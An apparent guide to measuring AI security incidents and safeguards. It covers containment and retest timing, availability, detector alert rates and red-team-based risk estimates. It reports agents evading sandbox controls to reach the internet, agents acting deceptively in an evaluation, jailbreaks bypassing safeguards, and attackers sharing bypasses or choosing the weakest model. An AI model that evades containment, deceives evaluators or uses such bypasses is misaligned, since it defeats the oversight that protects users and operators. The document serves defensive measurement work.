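Containment ends when the activity can no longer continue, which rules out the first row. For activity within this evaluation, 20 July is the best choice. For when the whole model family was out of operation, the date to use is 29 July, because the shutdown reported on 23 July turned out to be incomplete. Before accepting a containment time, a buyer should ask what the vendor stopped and how it checked that nothing else was still running.

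### Notification, and dates that give only the month

An organisation may notify several parties about an incident, and each notification needs its own timestamp. AISI told GitHub, the platform on which its agents had acted, before publishing its account on 4 August, seven days after detection. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) confirms the publication date. If a metric counts only the first notification, an organisation can score well by telling its own lawyers promptly, even if it tells everyone else late.

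In the Medicare case, the access took place on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. Only the month of detection is given, so the time to detect was between 44 and 74 days and the time to notify was between 10 and 40 days, for a total of 84 days.

A delay of 10 days could mean that OpenAI first checked what had happened, but 40 days would be much harder to justify. Statutory deadlines tend to run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so if it is vague about that date, it is hard to tell whether it met them.

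### Repair without a retest

OpenAI's first repair of Artifactory shows why a retest needs a broad goal. The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 on 6 July, with the known weakness blocked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed later that day, and a tester who looked only at those attempts could have declared the problem solved. But agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and went on to exploit a separate weakness that OpenAI had not known about.

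The repair may have fully closed the first weakness, but the control was meant to keep agents off the internet, and it had failed again. A retest should therefore have two parts. Testers first repeat the original attack to check whether that particular weakness is closed. They then spend a fixed number of hours looking for other ways to get the same result, which gives some evidence about the safeguard as a whole.

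After the incident, OpenAI worked with JFrog, which develops Artifactory, to reproduce the weaknesses and validate the patches. This is closer to a verified repair than an announcement that a fix is in place, but without a date for it, we can't calculate a duration.

OpenAI has stated that it fixed two vulnerabilities that government testers at CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, within one business day. That is a fast repair, but a buyer would also need to know the date on which someone tried the attacks again to calculate the time to verified repair.

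AISI tried to retest GPT-5.5, but the configuration problem described earlier prevented it from verifying the final version. The time to verified repair is therefore censored, because the repair had not been verified when OpenAI published its system card. OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 by repeating its own automated attack after adding protections, but the success rates it published do not show how many days the repair took.

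For each weakness, the benefits agency should ask its vendor for the date of the report, the date the fix reached the live product, and the date and result of the retest. The vendor should also name whoever carried out the retest. If the retest date is missing, the agency keeps the weakness on its list as open.

### Why average response times mislead

Suppose the benefits agency contained five incidents last year, after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 200 hours. The mean is 41.6 hours, which is not close to any of the five times because the longest incident accounts for 96% of the total. The median, 2 hours, is typical of four incidents but does not reflect the 200-hour one, which probably did the most damage.

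Each figure can also miss an improvement:

| Containment times in hours | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Last year: 1, 2, 2, 3, 200 | 41.6 | 2 |
| Staff halve the four short times: 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 200 | 40.8 | 1 |
| Staff shorten only the longest: 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 | 5.6 | 2 |

With so few incidents, the agency should list all the times. An organisation with hundreds can report the median, the longest time, and the share of incidents that took longer than a limit it set in advance. It should also include incidents still open at the end of the year, as censored results. If it leaves them out, its average looks better because the worst cases have not finished. The survival curve used for time to bypass works here too.

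In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested whether mean time to repair can show that an organisation has improved. He randomly divided records of real outages at internet companies into two groups, shortened the outages in one group, and compared the means. He repeated this simulation many times. The means often failed to show the improvement, and sometimes the group with shortened outages had the longer mean. The means also differed noticeably when he hadn't shortened any outages.

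His data came from ordinary service outages, but the problem lies in the shape of the data. Incident durations are skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and a mean of skewed data is imprecise. In the agency's five containment times, the standard deviation is about twice the mean. Suppose this ratio also holds for an agency with 25 incidents a year. The standard error of its yearly mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of incidents:

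*2 / √25 = 0.4, or 40% of the mean*

If the agency shortens every incident by 20% in the second year, the improvement is only half as large as this error, so the mean will still be higher than in the first year about one time in three. The agency would need about 1,300 incidents in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed durations, the agency can compare their logarithms, which reduces the number of incidents it needs to about 500 a year. That is still far more than most agencies will ever record.

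A small agency learns more by looking at where the time went in each incident. In the invented case at the start of this section, the alert took 53 hours to appear, an employee took another 90 minutes to read it, and switching off the tool took half an hour. Training staff to switch off the tool faster would therefore help little. The agency can also repeat the same drill every few months, which removes the differences between incidents that make yearly averages noisy.

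### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Averages cover only the incidents that someone has found, so the mean time to detect can rise when monitoring improves. Suppose the agency noticed five incidents last year after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 days, a mean of 2 days. It then searches its old logs and finds two more, which had gone unnoticed for 200 and 300 days. The mean rises to 73 days, while the median stays at 2. A supervisor who looked only at the mean would criticise the agency for an increase that came from its own search.

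AISI is in a similar position because it is auditing its past evaluations for comparable behaviour it may have missed. If it finds an old case, the time to detect that case could be far longer than three days. It is sensible to list such findings separately from those of everyday monitoring, and to group incidents by the date they began.

It also helps to record whether the organisation's own monitoring, a later audit or an outsider first noticed each incident. AISI's monitoring caught its agents, whereas in the intrusion at Hugging Face the victim noticed before the developer did. An organisation that hears about most of its incidents from victims, journalists or customers probably has others it doesn't know about.

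The agency can estimate how many incidents it misses by planting harmless ones, as it planted weaknesses for its red team. For example, over several months it could have the assistant send 20 fictitious files to an outside address that the agency controls, without telling the staff who monitor the system. If they notice 12 of the files within a week of the transfer, their detection rate is 60%.

If the agency recorded 30 real incidents in the same period, the true number would be about 30 / 0.6 = 50, which means it missed about 20. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the true number could be anywhere from 37 to 83. The estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as the planted ones. Staff who have learned to spot fictitious files sent to one address may still overlook an assistant that reads files it has no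 reason to open.

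## Recording downtime and anomalous events

When the benefits agency switched off its assistant's email tool, it stopped the leak and began the downtime. Claimants' files had been leaking for 55 hours by then, but every part of the assistant was working, so its availability over that period was 100%. NIST's entry on security metrics also covers resilience, which the copy on myctrl.tools describes as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Downtime is a reasonable measure of that ability, provided the agency knows why the system was down.

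### What an availability figure includes

Availability is uptime divided by total time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A target of 99% allows just over 7 hours, and 99.99% about 4 minutes. If the vendor only has to meet 99.9% over a whole year, its system can be down for almost 9 hours in a single working day and still meet the target.

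Many outages affect only some users. OpenAI and other operators count these at 30%, according to Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*:

*scaled downtime = minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage*

This discount for partial outages can decide whether a service meets its availability target. From July 2023 to August 2024, Anthropic reported 1,675 minutes of outage for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. All of these outages were partial, so they count as 502 scaled minutes, and availability is 99.92%. Without the discount, it would be 99.72%, below a 99.9% target.

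OpenAI's status page reports availability as an aggregate across all tiers, models and error types, and notes that an individual customer's availability may differ. The agency therefore needs its own measurement, such as a script that asks the assistant a harmless question every minute. The script has to check the answer as well as the connection. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that run language models from several providers, concludes that the most dangerous failures are mostly silent, meaning that the server returns its normal success code but the content is corrupt. If the assistant told every claimant that no claim existed, a monitor that checked only the connection would still record it as available.

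### What outage studies have measured

Chu and colleagues collected all the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot platform Character.AI had published on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The data cover eight services and more than 500 incidents. Time to resolve runs from the operator's notice that it is investigating to its notice that the problem is over. These are the results for five of the services:

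| Service | Median time to resolve | Mean time to resolve | Mean availability | Days without an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 3.64 hours | 99.66% | 88.9% |
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 2.56 hours | 99.82% | 92.7% |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 3.16 hours | 99.84% | 93.1% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.81 hours | 99.92% | 94.0% |
| Character.AI | 1.00 hours | 3.95 hours | 99.59% | 90.9% |

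The means are two to four times the medians because about 6% to 8% of incidents lasted more than a day. ChatGPT's 99.66% availability amounts to about two and a half hours of scaled downtime a month, but the downtime was uneven, and availability fell to 77% on the worst day. Incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so an office on the US west coast would have noticed more downtime than a 24-hour average suggests.

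Operators can also record the start of an incident too late. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to rise at around 17:30 on DownDetector, a website that collects them. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56 and declared the problem resolved at 20:56. The incident lasted 3 hours according to OpenAI's report, but users had problems for almost three and a half hours.

A newer and much larger registry covers January 2025 to October 2026. The preprint *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) merges 8,189 reports on 30 providers into 5,868 incidents. Counting the raw reports would have been misleading because one outage can produce many of them. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage of its Kimi service.

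Wu then selects 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and one day, all at companies that train their own models. Anthropic had 303 of them, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. OpenAI's disruptions lasted about 5 hours on average and Anthropic's just under 3. Chu and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. The totals can't be converted into availability because they combine several products and leave out short outages.

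### How many outages have a security cause

Neither data set shows how many outages attackers caused. In the older one, only 6% of incident reports include a postmortem, an explanation the operator publishes afterwards. In Wu's registry, 95% of vendors' status reports give no root cause.

When vendors explained one of the 709 disruptions, they blamed an upstream cloud service in 27% of cases, a deployment or configuration change in 20%, too little capacity in 19%, software bugs in 15% and network routing in 14%. The remaining 5% covers everything else, including attacks, although an attack that floods a service with requests could be counted as a capacity problem. If vendors explained these disruptions as rarely as they explain outages in general, the percentages would rest on only about 35 cases.

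In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. As Microsoft engineers, they had access to internal logs and postmortems. They attributed about 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% to infrastructure. None of their four categories is for attacks, so an attack that exhausted resources would be counted as an engine failure.

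Attacks probably rarely cause such outages, since neither Wu nor the Microsoft engineers needed a category for them. But the researchers did not count attacks separately, so a buyer can't treat these studies as proof that attackers cause almost no downtime.

The benefits agency can avoid this gap by recording a cause for each outage, with "unknown" as a permitted entry. One month's log might contain the following:

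| Cause | What happened | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A server crashed | 30 minutes |
| Attack | Someone flooded the website with requests | 12 minutes |
| Maintenance | The vendor installed an announced update at night | 2 hours |
| Deliberate shutdown | Staff took the assistant offline because it was showing claimants other people's letters | 24 hours |

Total availability was 96.3%. If the agency counts only downtime from faults and attacks, availability was just over 99.9%. Claimants care about the 96.3%, because they could not use the assistant during any downtime, whatever the cause. The 99.9% is better for judging whether the vendor's service is reliable.

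### Why a downtime target can discourage a shutdown

Suppose the contract promises 99.9% uptime each month, counts all downtime, and cuts the monthly fee by a tenth if the vendor misses the target. In a 30-day month, that allows about 43 minutes of downtime. The assistant has already been down for 42 minutes when an engineer notices the first misdirected letter. Taking the assistant offline for two more minutes would cost the vendor a tenth of its fee, while leaving it on during the investigation would cost the vendor nothing under this clause.

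The same clause encourages the vendor to restore a service too early. After the leak in the previous section, the agency kept the email tool off for 308 hours, until the retest. Even with the discount for partial outages, this counted as 92 hours of downtime. The vendor could have avoided more than half of that by switching the tool back on as soon as it had installed the new filter, before anyone knew whether the filter worked.

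Making a vendor pay for every minute its system is offline conflicts with NIST's Playbook. *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on handling risks, asks organisations to determine whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed", and the payments give the vendor a financial reason to decide that it should.

The agency should therefore leave deliberate safety shutdowns out of the target and report them separately. These shutdowns still disrupt service. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of Ethereum addresses that released new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running continued to trade. A shutdown of the agency's assistant could similarly leave existing payments untouched but prevent people from asking about new claims. For this reason, the agency should also report total availability and note what claimants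 could use instead, such as a telephone line.

A vendor might also relabel an ordinary crash as a safety shutdown to avoid the penalty. The contract can require the vendor to name the alert or finding that led to each shutdown and the person who made the decision.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and suspended both three days later. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Amazon researchers had described a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Since the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable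 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days of downtime. A 99.9% uptime target would allow that much downtime over about 52 years.

The government ordered the restriction and Anthropic chose only how to carry it out, so the shutdown was not purely voluntary. Anthropic also disputed how serious the bypass was, saying that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. It argued that companies could hardly release advanced models if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal.

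Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that "any bypass" would be an unworkable trigger. Such a rule would have shut down every system AISI has tested. The agency needs to set a narrower trigger in advance, such as any disclosure of a protected address.

The log should also show whether the agency, the vendor or a public authority decided on the shutdown, because each case calls for different precautions. In InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that using several cloud providers doesn't protect a customer from a regulatory decision about the model's developer. A model from another developer is a better backup, and it also helps with ordinary faults. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies, but when one Anthropic service had an outage,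 each of the others had one the same day more than 80% of the time.

Fable 5 returned to service with a new classifier. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The service is only partly available to those users, so the agency could log such periods as "restricted" and list the functions affected.

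### How long a shutdown takes

An organisation that has never switched its system off may not know how long a shutdown takes. Shutdown time runs from the decision to shut down to the system's last action. Time to contain also includes the time people spend deciding.

The agency can measure shutdown time in a drill. Suppose a manager decides at 10:00 to take the assistant offline. The employee on duty lacks permission to switch it off and reaches a colleague who has it at 10:25. The colleague switches the assistant off at 10:30, but letters already in the queue keep going out until 10:50. The shutdown takes 50 minutes, and the agency now knows that it should give more people permission and find a way to stop the queue.

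For each real shutdown and each drill, the agency records what it switched off, who decided to do so and why, and the times of the decision, the last action and the service's return. If a drill takes much longer than the previous one, someone may have added a tool that the switch does not control.

### Why the number of alerts depends on the detector

Anthropic says its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but may also flag legitimate coding and debugging more often than before. Blocked requests could therefore have risen in July even if the number of attackers did not.

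The same problem affects any count of anomalous events. Suppose the agency's assistant handles a million sessions a month, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The expected number of alerts is:

*10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009*

Only 9 of these alerts are real. The false alarms dominate because there are about 100,000 harmless sessions for every malicious one. The agency then makes the detector stricter, so that it needs stronger evidence before it raises an alert:

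| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Alerts | 1,009 | 107 |
| Real attacks among the alerts | 9 | 7 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 3 |

Alerts fall by almost 90%, although the number of attacks is the same and the detector misses three times as many of them. Anyone who saw only the alerts might conclude that the system had become safer.

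The strict setting can still be the better choice when staff time is limited. If an employee needs 5 minutes per alert, reading the 1,009 alerts from the sensitive setting takes 84 hours, while reading the 107 from the strict setting takes 9. With only 20 hours available, staff can read 240 alerts. They would find about 2 of the 10 attacks if they picked alerts at random under the sensitive setting, compared with 7 if they read every alert under the strict one.

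The alert count is also a poor indicator of how many attacks there are. Under the sensitive setting, twice as many attacks would add only 9 alerts, whereas 10% more harmless sessions would add 100.

The term "false-alarm rate" is also ambiguous. A vendor may report a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that its detector flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, even though 99.1% of the alerts in the same example are false. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 11.0% for Microsoft's generative AI services and 3.8% for its other cloud services, apparently as a share of recorded incidents.

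Their study also shows that monitors can miss many incidents. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because many of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. These incidents were mostly technical failures, but an attack detector built for ordinary network traffic can miss attacks on AI systems for the same reason.

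### What to record beside the count

The agency needs a few more figures to interpret a change in the number of alerts. It also sends 20 planted attacks through the assistant each month, which the other rows leave out:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Detector version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Threshold | Sensitive | Strict |
| Alerts | 1,009 | 107 |
| Alerts reviewed | 200, chosen at random | All 107 |
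| Confirmed attacks | 2 | 7 |
| Planted attacks caught | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Confirmed attacks rose from two in March to seven in April, but staff reviewed only about 200 of the 1,009 alerts in March. If the same share of the unreviewed alerts were real attacks, the March alerts included about 10. The detector caught 90% of the planted attacks that month, so the estimated total for March is about 11. In April it caught 70%, so the seven confirmed attacks suggest a total of about 10. The March estimate is very rough, since finding two attacks in 200 alerts is compatible with a true total of up to about 40.

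Reviewing a random sample of sessions without an alert would be a poor substitute for the planted attacks. Under the strict setting, only 3 of almost a million such sessions are malicious, so a sample of 1,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

Whenever the agency changes the detector, it should run the old version alongside the new one for a month. Both versions then process the same sessions, so any difference in the number of alerts comes from the change.

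## Turning bypass and response times into an estimate of risk

A safeguard that holds for 7 hours gives little protection if the defender needs three days to notice the attack. An early rule for combining such times comes from Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998), a journal article that he followed with the book *Time Based Security* in 1999. Protection is sufficient if

*P > D + R*

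where P is the time an attacker needs to get through, D is the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender then needs to stop it. If D + R is longer than P, the attacker can do damage for the difference, D + R − P. This period is the exposure.

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at the first blow, so P, the time the protection holds, is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the thieves have about 121 seconds. He also sets P to zero for computer networks, because nobody knows how long their protections will hold. In Times Higher Education, he advises defenders to speed up detection and reaction so that they can rely less on protection, which he considers unmeasurable. Red teams can now measure P for AI systems, at least for the attackers they imitate, so there is less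 reason to set it to zero.

The rule also shows which improvement would help most. All the values in this example are hypothetical:

| | P | D | R | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 hours | 72 hours | 1 hour | 66 hours |
| Response twice as fast | 7 hours | 72 hours | 0.5 hours | 65.5 hours |
| Safeguard holds twice as long | 14 hours | 72 hours | 1 hour | 59 hours |
| Detection within 4 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | None, with 2 hours to spare |

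Detection accounts for 72 of the 73 hours, so halving R barely shortens the gap. Doubling P shortens it by only 7 hours, whereas fast enough detection would close it completely.

The calculation works only if P and D start at the same moment. P runs from the attacker's first attempt, but an incident record may measure detection time from the first harmful action, which comes after the bypass. If the 72 hours start at that action, the 7 hours the attacker spent beforehand don't shorten the exposure, which is then 73 hours. A strong safeguard gives the defender extra time only if the monitoring system can detect failed attempts.

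Averages can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose P averages 7 hours and D + R averages 5, so the rule holds on average. If the two times are independent and exponentially distributed, the attacker still gets through before the defender stops him in about 42% of cases (5 / (7 + 5)).

### Effort instead of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) argues that time is rarely the right unit for measuring security. The paper starts from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. But a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so a long quiet period doesn't prove that it is secure.

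One proposal is to measure the effort attackers spend. Effort can include working time, money, skill and practice on a different system. This measure also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as offering an employee a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

This gives a distribution of effort to breach, which is the survival curve from the test calculations measured in effort instead of hours. To estimate the risk for a year, the agency also needs to know how much effort attackers will put in that year. Littlewood and colleagues treated this as a separate question because it depends on the system's environment and is hard to determine.

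At the benefits agency, the ten testers needed about 110 hours of work per bypass. If equally skilled attackers together spend 20 hours a month on the assistant, the agency can expect a first bypass after five and a half months. If a news report attracts more attackers and they spend 200 hours a month, the expected time falls to about 17 days, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the attacker's reward and the owner's loss also differ. A claimant's address may be worthless to nearly everyone who could extract it, so few people will put much effort into getting it, but the harm to the claimant can still be severe. The agency therefore has to estimate the effort and the harm separately.

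The 17-day estimate is based on a constant rate. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this assumption, because attackers try their best ideas first but also learn from failures. In experiments on ordinary computers, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) found in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that the times between breaches fit a constant rate only in the main phase of the attack, after the attackers had learned about the system and before they had to invent new methods.

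*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) examined the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Models that assumed a constant rate of intrusion fitted the data less well than others, and later intrusions on the same computer tended to come faster. A constant rate is therefore only a first approximation, and after one bypass the agency should be prepared for the next to come sooner.

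### Where the rule breaks down for AI systems

In Schwartau's example, thieves have to stop when the police arrive, but someone who has extracted a protected address from the agency's assistant still knows it after the agency switches the assistant off. A fast response can limit how many addresses the attacker gets, but a single address is enough to endanger a claimant. For this kind of harm, the agency has to prevent the bypass. The rule works better for harm that builds up over time, such as the 55-hour leak.

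The attacker may also do most of the work where the defender cannot see it. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, he can practise on a private copy for 6 hours and 54 minutes, then spend the last 6 minutes on the agency's website. A red team that worked the same way would report a P of 7 hours, but the agency would have only 6 minutes to detect and stop the attack.

An attacker who wants the model's help but not the agency's data can use a private copy of the model instead of the website. Nobody can monitor or patch that copy, so the exposure lasts as long as someone keeps one.

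P also applies only to attackers who have to find a bypass themselves. Once someone has shared a bypass, the next attacker needs only the time it takes to copy it.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate how much harm an AI assistant would add in a year. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, linking tests to risk in this way would let developers set thresholds for test results and base release decisions on them.

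The example deals with novices, defined as people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would make. Red-team members then try to get answers despite the safeguards. For each member, the developer plots an evasion-cost curve, which shows the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Partly useful answers receive partial credit.

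These curves contain more information than a single time to bypass. One tester may need 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak and then get every answer within minutes, while another needs 2 hours for each answer. After a little over 20 hours, both have 10 answers. Ten more would take the first tester minutes and the second another 20 hours.

The developer then adjusts the curves for account bans. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, because with real bans they would spend much of their time getting new accounts and the results would vary more. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks for a new account, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use. If a tester worked for 12 hours and would have lost three accounts, each of which takes 5 hours to replace, the adjusted time is 27 hours. The benefits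 agency could treat its lockouts the same way.

After combining the adjusted curves and extending them beyond the tested period, the developer needs a time-cost curve. This gives a novice's chance of causing the harm for each amount of time invested. Experts estimate one such curve for novices without the assistant and another for novices with an unguarded version, partly from tests of what the model can do. Safeguards shift the second curve to the right. If the attacker needs r answers, could get Q answers per hour from the unguarded version, and needs E(r) hours to evade the safeguards for all of them, then:

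*chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) hours = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q hours*

If 100 hours with the unguarded assistant give an attacker a 2% chance of success and the safeguards add another 100 hours, the attacker needs 200 hours for the same 2% chance.

Finally, experts estimate how many hours attackers are willing to spend. Averaging the chance of success over this distribution gives the expected harm per year:

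*attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success*

In the following invented example, there are 50 attempts a year, and the safeguards add 100 hours to each:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 200 hours | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
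| 300 hours | 10% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.3** | **2.0** | **0.6** |

Uplift is the number of successes a year that the assistant adds. It would be 1.7 without safeguards and is 0.3 with them. The developer multiplies uplift by the harm per success and compares the result with its threshold.

The published formula for the risk without the assistant contains the curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake. In this example, the formula as published would give an uplift of −1.4, which would mean that the assistant prevented harm.

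### One month to react

The estimate is valid only while the safeguards remain effective, so the developer in the safety case keeps testing them after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example values, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak, because people need time to turn answers into large-scale harm. This is Schwartau's rule on a longer timescale, with three months for P and one month for D + R, except that P now also includes the time people need to cause harm after the bypass.

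But the safety case is ambiguous about whether the month includes detection. A footnote counts the time to notice the risk as part of the month, while the main argument starts the month when the developer identifies the risk. If the developer took two and a half months to notice the risk and another month to make the correction, the correction would come two weeks too late.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause the harm within days. They leave such fast harms as an open question, and find this kind of safety case hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm. The agency's protected addresses are an example, since one answer can cause the harm.

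### Which assumptions carry the weight

The red team supplies only part of the estimate. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm per success and how much time attackers are willing to spend. In the example above, if 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, were willing to spend 300 hours, and only 50% would stop at 100 hours, the uplift would rise by half, from 0.3 to 0.45, and no test of the safeguards would reveal the experts' mistake.

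The estimate also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed. In the simulation, a published jailbreak makes every attempt easier but does not attract new attackers. If publication doubled the number of attempts, the risk would cross the threshold in less than three months.

Because the estimate is restricted to novices, the developer also has to show that the assistant could not cause comparable harm in any other way, for instance by helping an experienced group. Without that evidence, the estimate covers only part of the risk, even if every number in it is right.

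Other assumptions seem easier to defend. One is that the testers are at least as capable as the novices they imitate, which the developer can ensure by hiring specialists, paying them for successful attacks and excluding people who own shares in the company. Another is that an assistant whose safeguards have been bypassed is as useful to attackers as one that never had any. That may once have been too pessimistic, because jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

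Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that developers can choose cautious values, though too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A supervisor should therefore ask for the result under several plausible sets of values. If the uplift stays below the threshold under all of them, the exact values matter less.

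### Forty times the bypass time, half the attackers

A longer time to bypass reduces risk mainly by making attackers give up. How many give up depends on how long each attacker is willing to keep trying. If that time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 hours, the share of attackers willing to try for at least t hours is e^(−t/10).

If a bypass takes 10 minutes, as it did for AISI on the weaker of its two systems, 98% of these attackers would carry on long enough to succeed. If it takes 7 hours, 50% would. This increase of about fortyfold only halves the number of successful attackers, because many people who would spend 10 minutes would also spend a working day. If it takes 70 hours, the share drops below 0.1%, so a further tenfold increase in time cuts the number of successful attackers by a factor of more than 500.

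These percentages depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. If 95% of attackers are willing to spend 5 hours on average and the other 5% are willing to spend 105 hours on average, the overall mean is still 10 hours.

| Time to bypass | One group, mean of 10 hours | Two groups, same overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 97% |
| 7 hours | 50% | 28% |
| 70 hours | 0.09% | 2.6% |

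Out of 1,000 attackers, the 70-hour safeguard would let through about one in the first case and 26 in the second. With a 7-hour safeguard, the two-group population looks less dangerous, so neither distribution is always the more cautious assumption. For strong safeguards, the result depends on the few persistent attackers, about whom experts probably know least.

The estimate also has to use the time the attacker would need, and AISI's 7 hours is the time experts needed. If novices needed five times as long (35 hours), the share in the one-group case would be 3% instead of 50%. Without a measured factor for converting expert time to novice time, the same test result is compatible with very different levels of risk.

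### How one shared bypass undoes the delay

The calculation above assumes that every attacker must find a bypass alone. With the 70-hour safeguard and 1,000 attackers from the one-group case, there is a 60% chance that at least one persists long enough to find a bypass. If that person publishes it and others can apply it in 10 minutes, about 980 people will be willing to use it.

The expected number of people with a working bypass therefore rises from about one to almost 600. If only one successful attacker in ten would publish, the number is still almost 90. The safeguard makes discovery rare, but it doesn't limit the damage once a bypass spreads.

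Attackers can also pass on unfinished work. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who has tried most of the possible passwords without success. She could sell her list to another attacker, who would then need much less effort to breach the system. Attackers could share failed jailbreaks in the same way, and someone checking logs of individual accounts might not see that two people had shared the work.

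Once a bypass is published, P is close to zero and the defender's speed matters most. If the 1,000 attackers arrive evenly over a year, a bypass that stays open for a month is available to about 80 of them, and one that the developer closes within a day is available to about 3. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. The red team may also search the internet for published bypasses and buy them, as a real attacker could.

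However, blocking a published prompt may not close the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues collected most of the techniques for their 1,500 attacks from research papers, code repositories, and jailbreaking forums and chat servers. They adapted most of these because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely known prompts. Many of the adapted attacks worked against two of the four flagship models. The reaction time in a risk estimate should therefore end when variations of the prompt fail in a retest, not when the developer blocks the original.

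### The weakest adequate model

An attacker who meets a strong safeguard can try a different model. Suppose three models could all help with the same harmful task, and the first model's safeguard holds for 70 hours, the second's for 7 hours, and the third's for 10 minutes. Attackers who know this will choose the third, and 98% of those in the one-group case will be willing to spend 10 minutes on it. That share stays the same if the first model's time doubles to 140 hours, but falls to 50% if the third's rises to 7 hours.

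Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could shop around for the weakest model. That model can differ by domain, and it may be an older version. An attacker who wanted help with biology would prefer Grok 4.3 while it remained available, because its biological jailbreaks no longer appeared in Grok 4.5.

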